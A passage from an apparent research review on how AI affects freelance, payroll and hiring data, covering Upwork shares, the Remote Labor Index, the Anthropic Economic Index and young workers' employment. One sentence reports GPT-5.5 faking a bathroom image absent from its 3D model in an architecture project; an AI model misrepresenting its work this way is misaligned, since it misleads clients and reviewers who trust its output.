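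| Category | Change in share of Upwork posts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mobile development | +2.27 |
| Software testing | +0.58 |
| Business writing | −0.10 |
| Scripts and utilities | −0.35 |
| Content writing | −0.57 |
| Web and mobile design | −0.68 |
| Web development | −1.98 |

Web development lost more than any other category, as the theory predicts for a market that gained in 2023 and then crossed the threshold. But mobile development gained the most, even though AI also writes code for mobile apps. The five software categories in the table together lost less than 0.2 points. If better AI coding had simply replaced programmers, all five should have lost.

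The difference may arise because a client can now describe a simple website to a chatbot and publish the result alone, while an app still has to work on many devices and get into the app stores. Cheaper code may also lead clients to ask for an app where they once settled for a website. Neither explanation has been tested, and both concern the whole project rather than the code.

Translation is not among the fifteen largest gains or losses, so its share of posts fell by no more than 0.09 percentage points and rose by no more than 0.04. It may have settled at a lower level or become too small to change much. Content writing was still shrinking three years after ChatGPT's release, from about 1.8 to 1.3 per cent of posts.

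These are shares, not numbers of jobs. Chin and colleagues do not give the total, but they mention that content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall between 2023 and 2025. Because the total was falling, a category could gain share while losing jobs.

They also compared what people use ChatGPT for with what clients buy from freelancers. Of 63 categories, 43 fitted a simple substitution pattern, in which freelance work lost share if people used ChatGPT heavily for it and gained share otherwise. About 32 would fit by chance. In six categories, freelancers gained share despite heavy ChatGPT use.

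Clients also post jobs that involve AI directly, such as adding a chatbot to an app or improving AI-generated video. Fixed budgets for these jobs are about 52 per cent higher than for other jobs in the same category and month. Hourly rates are only 1.5 per cent higher, but freelancers hired by the hour work 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days. Clients who bring AI into a project seem to buy more labour at about the same price. This doesn't show that AI made the projects larger, because clients with large projects may be more likely to mention AI.

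### What happens to experienced freelancers

The inflection-point model treats all freelancers as identical, but in Qiao and colleagues' data, experienced translators lost about 14 per cent of their jobs and less experienced ones about 4 per cent. Hui, Reshef and Zhou also found that freelancers with better records lost more. Either ChatGPT made a good translator's advantage less valuable, or the experienced translators expected the decline and left first.

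Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They trained a model to predict who gets hired from freelancers' profiles and measured how much each kind of profile information contributed to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, education, experience and reputation became about 7.8 per cent less important in the most exposed categories relative to unexposed ones, while the hourly rate became 1.1 per cent more important. Demand moved towards cheaper freelancers, and the effect was still growing at the end of the period.

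This resembles what Autor and Thompson found for inventory clerks, whose pay fell as the job came to need less expertise. Siddiq and Zhang could see only profiles that still existed in March 2026, so they missed anyone who had closed their account. Those people probably did worst, so the study may understate the change.

### How many whole projects AI can finish

The Remote Labor Index, a test built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures AI capability directly on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, whereas market data show only its effects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total and were worth over $140,000, or about $580 each. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and count it as a success if it is at least as good.

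The best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects when the test came out in 2025. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent. These figures are for AI working alone, and they are low compared with the share of tasks AI can do for a freelancer who combines the results. AI can therefore do most of the work in a freelance job long before a client can do without the freelancer.

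The researchers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project. A client who spent all of it, and hired a freelancer whenever the AI failed, would need a success rate of about 26 per cent to break even on an average project, even if checking were free. The actual success rate was 15.8 per cent. If the AI cost $50, the client would save about $42 a project at that success rate, but two hours of checking at the freelancer's average hourly rate would use up the saving. A client who knew which projects suited the AI would do better. The success rate also rose more than sixfold in less than a year.

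Checking the work is also hard to automate. An AI judge tuned to agree with human judges about older models' work passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 per cent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was not in its 3D model. A reviewer has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this, which is the kind of computer work that AI agents still do worst.

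## Usage logs and surveys: what firms and workers hand to AI

Records from freelance platforms show which jobs clients stop buying, but not what clients do with AI instead. AI companies hold some of that information. Since early 2025 Anthropic has published reports on how people use Claude, called the Anthropic Economic Index. Demirer and colleagues used the index to test whether people use AI for runs of neighbouring tasks, and researchers studying payroll data use it to sort occupations. Surveys of firms and workers include people who don't appear in one company's records.

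### How the Index sorts conversations

Anthropic samples about a million records from each of two sources: Claude.ai, its chat product, and its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. Claude then matches each record to a task in the O*NET database and classifies the interaction as one of five types. The wiki page *Automation vs. Augmentation* briefly defines the types. The accounts clerk's examples in the table are invented.

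| Type | What the user does | Example | Index category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over the task with minimal back-and-forth | Asks for a payment reminder | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Reports results back until the task is done | Pastes in a spreadsheet's error messages until a formula works | Automation |
| Task iteration | Refines the work together with Claude | Rewrites a budget note with it, paragraph by paragraph | Augmentation |
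| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Asks how to record a prepayment | Augmentation |
| Validation | Has Claude check the user's own work | Asks it to find mistakes in a finished reconciliation | Augmentation |

The feedback loop is hard to classify. In the June 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then asks for a more casual version. That user has read and judged the email, which looks a lot like task iteration.

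### The split since early 2025

The June edition focuses on what people produce with Claude and how much they delegate, so the latest overall split between automation and augmentation for chat users comes from February 2026.

| Sample from Claude.ai | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| March 2025 | 55% | 42% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
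| February 2026 | 53% | 44% |

Most of these figures come from *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), the January 2026 edition, which looks back over the first year. The March 2025 figures come from the wiki page, and the February 2026 figures from *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary on the same site. The remaining few per cent of conversations fit neither category.

Directive conversations account for most of the change. Their share rose from 27 per cent in January 2025 to 39 per cent in August, then fell to 32 per cent in November. Anthropic suggests new features, such as file creation and a memory of past conversations, may have led people back to collaborating with Claude. In January 2026 it still thought the underlying trend was towards automation, but automation fell another percentage point in the next sample.

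In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77 per cent of business use of the API as automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. One would expect this difference, since a program sends the API requests and nobody is there to hold a conversation.

The API trend after that is hard to interpret. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March 2026 edition, uses data from a week in February and reports that automation in API traffic fell sharply after November while augmentation rose only slightly. A larger share of requests must therefore have fallen into neither category. The likely cause is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had become a large part of API traffic and splits a job into many small requests that the Index labels separately. A developer may give one instruction and leave, but few of the resulting requests look like delegation. The trade publication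 PPC Land also attributes the fall to how the Index classifies workflows.

The growth of Claude Code also makes the chat figures harder to interpret, because work that moves to an agent can become automated without changing the automation share in chat. Suppose people have 100 conversations with Claude, 45 of them automated. Twenty of these conversations, nine of them automated, then move to an agent, where people delegate all the work. The chat product keeps 80 conversations, 36 of them automated, so its automation share is still 45 per cent, but 56 of the original 100 pieces of work are now automated.

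The June edition has evidence that something like this happens. Anthropic had Claude rate how much it could decide for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap arises because people delegate more of the same kind of work to Claude Code. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has one human prompt.

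### How a label turns 54 per cent into 21

*The AI Skills Shift* uses the Index's data to report that 78.7 per cent of AI interactions are augmentation. It counts only directive interactions, 21.3 per cent of the total, as automation. The Index's own definition also includes feedback loops, which make up 32.5 per cent, so automation is 53.8 per cent and augmentation is 46.2 per cent. The augmentation share consists of learning, at 29.9 per cent, and task iteration and validation, at 16.3 per cent together.

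The percentages are also shares of 3,364 tasks, not of conversations, and each task seems to count equally however often people use Claude for it. Correcting errors in software made up 6 per cent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, but as one task among 3,364 it would have a weight of 0.03 per cent. The data are probably old, too. Anthropic's public data collection, *EconomicIndex* (2025), includes a file of automation and augmentation by task in its March 2025 release. If the paper used that file, a figure published in April 2026 as a description of current use is about a year out of date.

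| Way of counting | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| By task, with feedback loops as augmentation | 21.3% | 78.7% |
| By task, with feedback loops as automation | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| By conversation, Index definition, March 2025 | 42% | 55% |

According to the paper, Anthropic's earlier work found augmentation ahead of automation by roughly four to one. But Anthropic's own figures for January 2025 are 56 per cent augmentation and 41 per cent automation, or about 1.4 to one.

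Feedback loops could still arguably be counted as augmentation, because someone who runs the code and reports that it failed has checked the machine's work. But by that standard many directive conversations, such as the clerk's request for a payment reminder, would also count as augmentation, and if every user read what Claude wrote, the share counted as automation would be close to zero.

Many tasks may have no natural label. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to classify 18,797 tasks in 124 economies, and one possible answer was that a technology could either replace or assist the worker, with neither clearly more typical. Roughly 45 to 55 per cent of the tasks exposed to automation received that answer. These labels describe what is feasible, not what firms do, but a classifier with only two labels must force many tasks into one or the other.

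### What a usage log leaves out

Suppose a bookkeeping firm's software sends bank statements to Claude through the API. A clerk checks every result while Claude gets 97 per cent of them right, and the firm stops checking when accuracy reaches 99 per cent. Anthropic can't tell from its log when the firm crosses this automation threshold, because the requests and answers are of the same kind before and after. Anthropic acknowledges that its tool covers only what happens within conversations, not how people use the output, and it now interviews users for that reason.

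Matching conversations to occupations brings further errors. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find that measures based on chat logs put too many conversations into generic activities that span many occupations. A request to tidy up a letter could come from a clerk, a solicitor or a student, and the log may not show which.

The users are also unrepresentative of the workforce. In April 2026 Anthropic began a survey of Claude users, which it linked to usage records for about 9,700 people. About 30 per cent of respondents work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American employees, and only 12 per cent are women. Women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's even after Anthropic adjusted for occupation, so the Index might look different if its users resembled the workforce.

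### What firms report

The US Census Bureau asks a national sample of businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In a special set of questions in the winter of 2023–24, it asked whether the business had used AI to perform tasks that employees used to do, which is close to asking whether AI had automated work or augmented it. Of the firms using AI, 26.6 per cent said yes.

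This question follows Acemoglu and colleagues' definition, which depends on whether a task moves from a worker to a machine, not on whether anyone checks the result. A firm that lets software draft its invoices and has a clerk approve each one could reasonably answer yes. A firm that uses AI to transcribe calls nobody used to transcribe would answer no, even if the machine works alone. The figure therefore measures how many firms using AI have given at least one employee task to a machine. It does not measure how many tasks were involved or whether the employees had less to do afterwards.

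The Bureau asked new questions about AI between 17 November 2025 and 8 February 2026, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) use the answers in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* to measure AI use by the whole firm, by business function and by worker task. They find that 18 per cent of firms used AI in some function. The figure is 32 per cent when weighted by employment, because large firms adopt AI more often, as models with fixed costs predict.

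Comparing the two rounds would be risky. In November 2025 the Bureau changed its AI questions from use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that wrote its job adverts with a chatbot would have answered no in October and yes in December without changing how it used AI. Even with identical wording, the share of AI-using firms that replace tasks could change because the 2023 users were early adopters and later adopters are different.

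Answers since the change are comparable but cover only a short period. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026, and that between 20 and 23 per cent expected to use it within six months. These figures do not show whether firms supervise the AI they use.

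Firm surveys usually have one person answer for the whole business. The owner of a small firm probably knows how its clerk uses a chatbot. At a firm with thousands of staff, the person who fills in the form may know which AI systems the firm has bought but not which AI drafts staff read before sending.

### What workers report

Bick and colleagues avoid that problem by asking workers. They survey about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 each quarter, using the core questions from the government's main employment survey so that they can weight and check the answers against it. Participants choose to join an online panel and receive between $1.65 and $2.75 for each response. Weighting corrects for age, education, income and similar traits, but people who take paid online surveys may still be more comfortable with new software than other people.

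Bick and colleagues reported in the July 2026 version of their paper that in 80 per cent of occupations and 40 per cent of job tasks, at least one worker in five used generative AI. In most of these, however, fewer than half did. Exposure measures explained only about half of the variation between workers, and some people used AI for many more tasks than others who did similar work.

In the threshold models, the firm decides whether to use the machine. If firms made that choice and their clerks did similar work at similar wages, nearly all of the clerks would use the machine or nearly none would. The survey's finding of partial adoption within a task suggests that individual workers often decide, although the workers surveyed are in different firms, and jobs with the same title can involve quite different work.

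Polls that ask directly about replacement give vaguer answers. Epoch AI and Ipsos surveyed more than 2,000 American adults, and Supercar Blondie's *Research finds AI has already automated job tasks* reports that 27 per cent of those who used AI said it had replaced parts of their job. The poll did not collect detailed examples of the tasks. A clerk who now edits AI drafts instead of writing them and a clerk whose AI-produced statements nobody checks any more could both fairly say that AI has replaced part of the job.

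In its survey, Anthropic asked users how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. People who delegated more to Claude gave higher answers, but it is unclear which caused which, because people who already trust AI are the most willing to hand work over. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year. They may know about parts of the job that beginners have not yet encountered, or they may have tested AI less.

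Respondents who delegated the most to AI were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding another job. Their optimism is weak evidence about labour demand, because workers who get more done with AI may not know whether their employer will need fewer people as a result. When asked what they hoped for in ten years, over half wanted to work with AI on things they found meaningful, and just over half wanted it to take over the tedious parts of their job. Respondents could express both hopes, and a firm that automates posting but leaves client meetings to people would satisfy both.

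### Did better models move firms to automation?

No log or survey in this section shows firms that stopped having people check AI output on a given task as models improved. Showing that would require records of who reviewed the output before and after a new model arrived, which neither Anthropic nor the Census Bureau collects.

The automation share of chat use jumped in August 2025. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Releases Report that Suggests AI Has ‘Potential’ to Displace Workers* reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, could not tell whether better models had caused the jump or people had become more willing to delegate. The share had fallen five points by the February 2026 sample, which coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model than any available in August. The fall does not show that people became more cautious, because coding work was moving out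 of the chat window over the same months.

Claude Code sessions show more autonomy than chat and Cowork sessions, and model capability does not seem to explain the whole gap. Claude Code sessions use Opus, then Anthropic's stronger class of model, 54 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for chat and Cowork. But among sessions that use Sonnet, a cheaper class, the autonomy gap is still 0.26 points. The product therefore seems to matter more than the model, though people who choose a coding agent may already be keener to delegate. In the threshold model, a good agent can raise the success rate and lower the checking cost with the same AI model, because it can test its own work and fix errors before anyone looks at it.

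Experienced users also seem to automate less. In the March 2026 report, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to give Claude directive instructions and more likely to iterate with it. Their conversations were also about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed, after Anthropic controlled for task, model and country. Claude itself judged success, and people who had a bad start may have left, so the comparison may overstate the advantage of long-standing users. The results don't support the idea that people stop supervising the tool once they know it well. Anthropic had suggested the year before that experienced users might automate more, and it says these results are evidence against that.

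The international pattern fits the threshold model no better. People in lower-income countries use Claude in more automated ways, even when Anthropic adjusts for the mix of tasks. If an error costs the same everywhere, people on low wages should keep checking Claude's work for longer, because their time costs less. Errors may cost less in poorer countries, or fewer people there may have the expertise to check. Much of the use there is also coursework, whereas the model describes firms minimising their costs.

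Interviews get closer to firms' decisions. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. The last finding agrees with the models in which gains arrive only after firms rearrange the work. However, customers who have succeeded with Claude are the most likely to accept such an interview.

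*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of checking under pressure. It found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Employees responded by building tools that make the agents' work visible and by monitoring whole pipelines. Some of the output presumably goes unread, and if so, staff stopped checking it partly because there was too much of it, as the model in *Queue & AI* would predict. Other firms may reach the point of leaving output unchecked later than Anthropic, which builds the model, employs people who know its weaknesses, and pays less for it than its customers do.

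## Payroll and hiring records: whether demand falls where AI automates

Usage logs show which tasks people give to AI, but not whether their employers then need fewer staff. Payroll records show workers' employers, ages and pay, but usually contain nothing about AI. Researchers have to combine the two to find out whether labour demand falls where AI automates tasks, and differences in how they do this explain much of the disagreement between their results.

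### Young workers in American payrolls

ADP is the largest payroll company in the United States, and its records show changes in employment almost as they happen. Using them, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent, relative to the least exposed, between late 2022 and September 2025. Older workers in the same occupations had no such fall. (The paper's text puts the estimate at 15 log points, which is nearer 14 per cent.)

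The study measures exposure using GPT-4 ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up, and divides occupations into five groups. Software developers and customer service staff are highly exposed, and nursing aides are not. The 16 per cent comes from comparing jobs within the same firm in the same month. If a software company hired too many people in the pandemic and then stopped all recruitment, its developers and cleaners would both be affected, so the comparison would remove the effect.

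Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended their data to June 2026 in an August revision of the paper. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms with continuous ADP records from January 2021. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. That shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025.

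Job losses were not widespread in the sample. Total employment rose by about 6 per cent, and by 4 per cent in the most exposed group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment has little effect on the total.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Base pay hardly differed by exposure, perhaps because firms are slow to change salaries, or because AI takes over both tasks that need expertise and tasks that don't, which have opposite effects on pay in Autor and Thompson's model. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

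The headline figure has therefore gone from 16 to 19 per cent, but the two are not comparable, because the 19 per cent does not control for what happened to each firm. The within-firm estimate is now smaller, with a fall up to June 2026 of about 7 per cent for the most exposed group and 11 per cent for the next. With the August 2025 version's stricter rules for selecting firms, the estimate for the most exposed group is 5 per cent and could be due to chance, while the older data gave 11 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had improved the matching of job titles to occupations and filled in missing titles, which affected about 30 per cent of the sample. The estimate for the most exposed group is fragile, since it halved after these changes, although the one for the second most exposed group stayed at 10 to 12 per cent.

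### Occupations where AI automates

To test whether the kind of AI use matters, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index's labels for conversations with Claude to measure how much of the use related to each occupation was automation and how much was augmentation. The table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 associated with scoring one standard deviation higher on one measure, holding the other measure and overall Claude use constant. A dagger marks estimates significant at the 5 per cent level.

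| Age | Automation, March 2025 labels | Automation, later labels | Augmentation, March 2025 labels | Augmentation, later labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8† | −8.4† | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6† | −4.1† | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | −1.8 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | −1.8† | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +2.4† | +2.4† |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | −0.4 | +1.5 | +1.4† |

Employment of young workers fell in occupations where Claude's users delegate whole tasks to it, but not in those where users work through problems with it. Workers over 40 did slightly better where augmentation was common. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this their most direct evidence on mechanism, with some justification. High interest rates or a slump in office work could reduce employment in AI-exposed occupations generally, but it is hard to see why they would do so only where people delegate work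 to a chatbot.

However, the labels describe only conversations, so they cannot show whether anyone checks the output or whether the user works in the occupation. They also date from 2025 and 2026, while the employment changes began in 2022. If a firm stopped hiring juniors for a reason unrelated to AI, the remaining staff might delegate more to Claude because they were short of help, and the table would look the same.

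The regression also includes only the three measures of Claude use. It doesn't control for education, which weakens the simpler comparison by exposure more than any other control does.

### Objections and replies

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that this could explain the fall in hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. In the firms they could follow from 2018, employment of young workers grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates reduces the gap to 17.8 points. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. The control is imperfect because it relies on how occupations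 responded to interest rates before 2020, when rates mostly affected industries that produce goods.

Another objection is that exposed jobs were in decline before ChatGPT, as Frank and others found. In ADP's data, young workers in exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on those in unexposed ones by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count 13 of those points as a return to normal, which was complete by November 2022, and the other 17 as new. This answers the claim that the whole fall is a correction of the pandemic boom, but it doesn't rule out a slower decline in office work that had already begun by then for other reasons.

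Young people also depend on hiring more than anyone else, so a general slowdown in recruitment hurts them first. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start work at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze would shrink the number of young workers in these jobs faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't need a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, though the sample for that age group is small.

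Education is harder to control for. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35 per cent graduates, so comparing occupations by exposure partly means comparing graduate jobs with other jobs. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimate from 17.9 points to 9.1. Controlling for interest rates and remote work as well cuts it to 8.0, an estimate that could be due to chance. School closures might explain why the estimate falls, since students who learned less during them would now be weaker candidates for graduate jobs. But AI is best at knowledge that people learn from books, so controlling for graduates may also remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without this control as a range.

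They defend the exposure measure by repeating the analysis with five others, one based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. With each of these, employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by 10 to 13 per cent in the most exposed group. The ranking of occupations therefore doesn't depend on one set of ratings, but all the measures score office work as more exposed and so share the problem with education.

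Whether remote work explains the link between AI exposure and junior hiring depends on the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts, and found that most of the link disappears once they account for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to ADP's records and found that the link with AI remained while the link with remote work disappeared.

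ADP's clients may also not be typical, since they are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of the most exposed young workers fell 13 points behind that of the least exposed in ADP's records, but only about 2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey, where the true gap could be zero. The sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree most on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers well ahead. Part of the difference arises because the Bureau changed the survey's weights in 2024. The estimated fall in junior employment therefore looks reliable for white-collar business but doubtful for the whole economy.

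### Average and concentrated exposure

Two equally exposed occupations can have different prospects, depending on how the exposure is spread across their tasks. Schmidt and colleagues found this in a century of patents. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) looks for the same pattern inside firms that adopted AI between 2010 and 2023.

Researchers searched résumés for people who build AI systems for their employers, used a language model to extract what each system did, and compared the descriptions with the tasks in the O*NET database. They counted an occupation as exposed at a firm if the firm's own systems resembled the occupation's tasks, so analysts may be exposed at one bank and not at another. The method misses firms that buy their AI from a supplier, and nearly all the systems in the data predate generative AI.

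Hampole and colleagues assume that AI which resembles a task takes over some of it, based on a check of job adverts. If one task was a standard deviation more exposed to AI than another in the same occupation, firm and year, the firm later asked for the related skills about 2 per cent less in its adverts.

Suppose two people each work 40 hours a week, split equally among five tasks, and a task's exposure is the share of its hours that the firm's AI saves.

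| Job | Exposure of the five tasks | Average | Concentration | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent with a basic chatbot | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 12 |
| Sales representative with automated expenses and travel | 0.9, 0.6, 0, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0.144 | 12 |

Concentration has the same definition as in the patent study. The sales representative can spend the 12 hours with customers, a task that the AI doesn't affect and that may bring in more sales. The chatbot, by contrast, reduces the time the support agent needs for every part of the job, so the firm can serve the same customers with fewer agents.

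Hampole and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in the average AI exposure of an occupation's tasks cuts its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5 per cent over five years. A similar rise in the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks increases the share by about 7.5 per cent. An occupation one standard deviation above the mean on both measures would therefore lose about 7 per cent of its share. Concentration would have to rise by nearly two standard deviations to offset a one-standard-deviation rise in average exposure.

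Firms that adopt AI may be growing anyway, so the researchers looked for a cause of adoption unrelated to a firm's prospects. They used the universities where each firm had traditionally recruited. If a bank had long hired from a university that later produced many AI graduates, adopting AI became cheaper for it than for a rival that had hired elsewhere. Firms that adopted AI for this reason grew faster in revenue, profits and employment.

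Growth at firms that adopt AI offsets most of the remaining losses. Within firms, employment in occupations near the top of the pay scale fell by about 3.1 per cent relative to the lowest-paid occupations. But these high-paid occupations' share of total employment rose slightly, because they are more common in firms that adopt AI, and those firms grew. Business, financial and engineering jobs still lost up to 2 per cent of their employment share over five years, and so did some jobs that AI hardly touches. Kitchen staff, for example, lost share because their employers seldom adopt AI and grew more slowly.

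These results support the task model, since the same firms show displacement, a shift of effort to the remaining tasks and a productivity effect. They do not separate automation from augmentation, because a system that works alone and one whose output a clerk checks both raise average exposure if they resemble the same task.

### Denmark: the same jobs with new tasks

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, measured AI use directly by surveying workers with Denmark's statistics office. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024, and the researchers linked their answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. They then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

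After two years, they found no effect on earnings, hours or hourly wages, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent, which is 800 kroner on monthly earnings of 40,000. The same holds for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large time savings.

Chatbots still changed work in Denmark. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided their own and trained staff, 93 per cent of workers had used one at work and 19 per cent said it saved them more than an hour a day. Among users, 85 per cent put the time they saved into other tasks. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 8 per cent of users had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with about 17 per cent where employers did promote them. Some of these tasks were reviewing what the AI produced and checking that it followed the rules, which is the checking cost in the threshold model.

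Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often to clerical or IT support work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's, but they were too few to raise the average. People who were already planning a move may have been the most eager to try a chatbot.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment of early-career workers had fallen in exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the United States. But the fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not, so if AI caused the fall, it was not through employers' own adoption.

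Two features of the study weaken that conclusion. About 40 per cent of workers in the comparison group had used chatbots at work, even though their employers offered no tools, training or encouragement. The records also end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much office work alone.

Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, follow firms for a year longer and reach a different result. They used an official survey to identify firms that first used AI in 2023, and compared each firm's employment with its previous trend. Relative to other firms, adopters' employment was 6 per cent below trend after two years and 11 per cent below by late 2025. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not lay off more. Their employment was 25 per cent below trend in exposed occupations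 and 7 per cent below in others. Wages did not change.

Timing and firm size probably explain much of the difference. By the end of 2024 the gap was probably no more than 6 per cent, and the larger firms had none. A firm that grew unusually fast before it adopted AI would also tend to fall behind its old path even if AI had no effect, and small firms' growth is especially erratic. But that would not obviously produce a much larger shortfall in exposed occupations than in the rest. Bonin and colleagues find that the shrinking adopters employ too few people to have a visible effect on total Danish employment.

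### Why seniors gain

Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, extend the comparison of adopters with other firms to 41 countries, using 1.25 billion job adverts and 154 million employment records. They count a company as an adopter if its adverts mention work with generative AI, and study its foreign affiliates. A subsidiary in Spain may start using AI because its parent in Germany did, for reasons largely unrelated to the Spanish labour market.

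Affiliates of companies that adopted AI reduced their share of junior staff relative to similar affiliates of other companies, mainly because senior employment grew. Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that senior employment at adopters rose by 6.7 per cent over five years and junior employment fell by 3 per cent. A firm that began with 100 of each would end with about 107 seniors and 97 juniors. Its total staff would grow by about 2 per cent, and its junior share would drop from 50 to 48 per cent, with about two-thirds of that drop due to the extra seniors.

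This milder-looking result is closer to the American one than it seems. Across all occupations, ADP's records show employment at ages 22 to 25 only 2 per cent lower than in November 2022, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss in more exposed ones. Chandar and Klein Teeselink also find signs that junior staff moved away from exposed occupations while senior staff moved into them.

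The threshold model suggests one way junior employment could fall while senior employment grows, even if no firm lets AI work unchecked. Suppose a junior clerk takes an hour to reconcile a statement and a senior clerk spends 12 minutes reviewing it. If the firm gives the junior's work to AI and the senior still reviews it, the task is augmented, because a person checks the result. But each statement now takes only the senior's 12 minutes, and if cheaper statements bring in more clients, the firm needs more reviewers. In payroll records, the junior seems to have been automated and the senior augmented. A fall in junior employment is therefore not evidence that firms have crossed the automation threshold.

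Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer a related explanation. They had a language model score about 7,500 job titles for how much each relies on codified knowledge, learned from books, and on tacit knowledge, gained through practice. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The result for older workers holds after controlling for education, but the result for young workers does not, so it may just reflect the gap between graduate and other jobs.

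### Graduates and job seekers

Data on job seekers support the finding about hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, reports that American unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Unemployed people in those occupations are taking longer to find jobs, but workers are not losing jobs faster. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that new graduates in the most exposed subjects were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13 per cent less, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from Germany's ifo Institute, also reports falling employment among career starters in exposed occupations, while total employment is stable.

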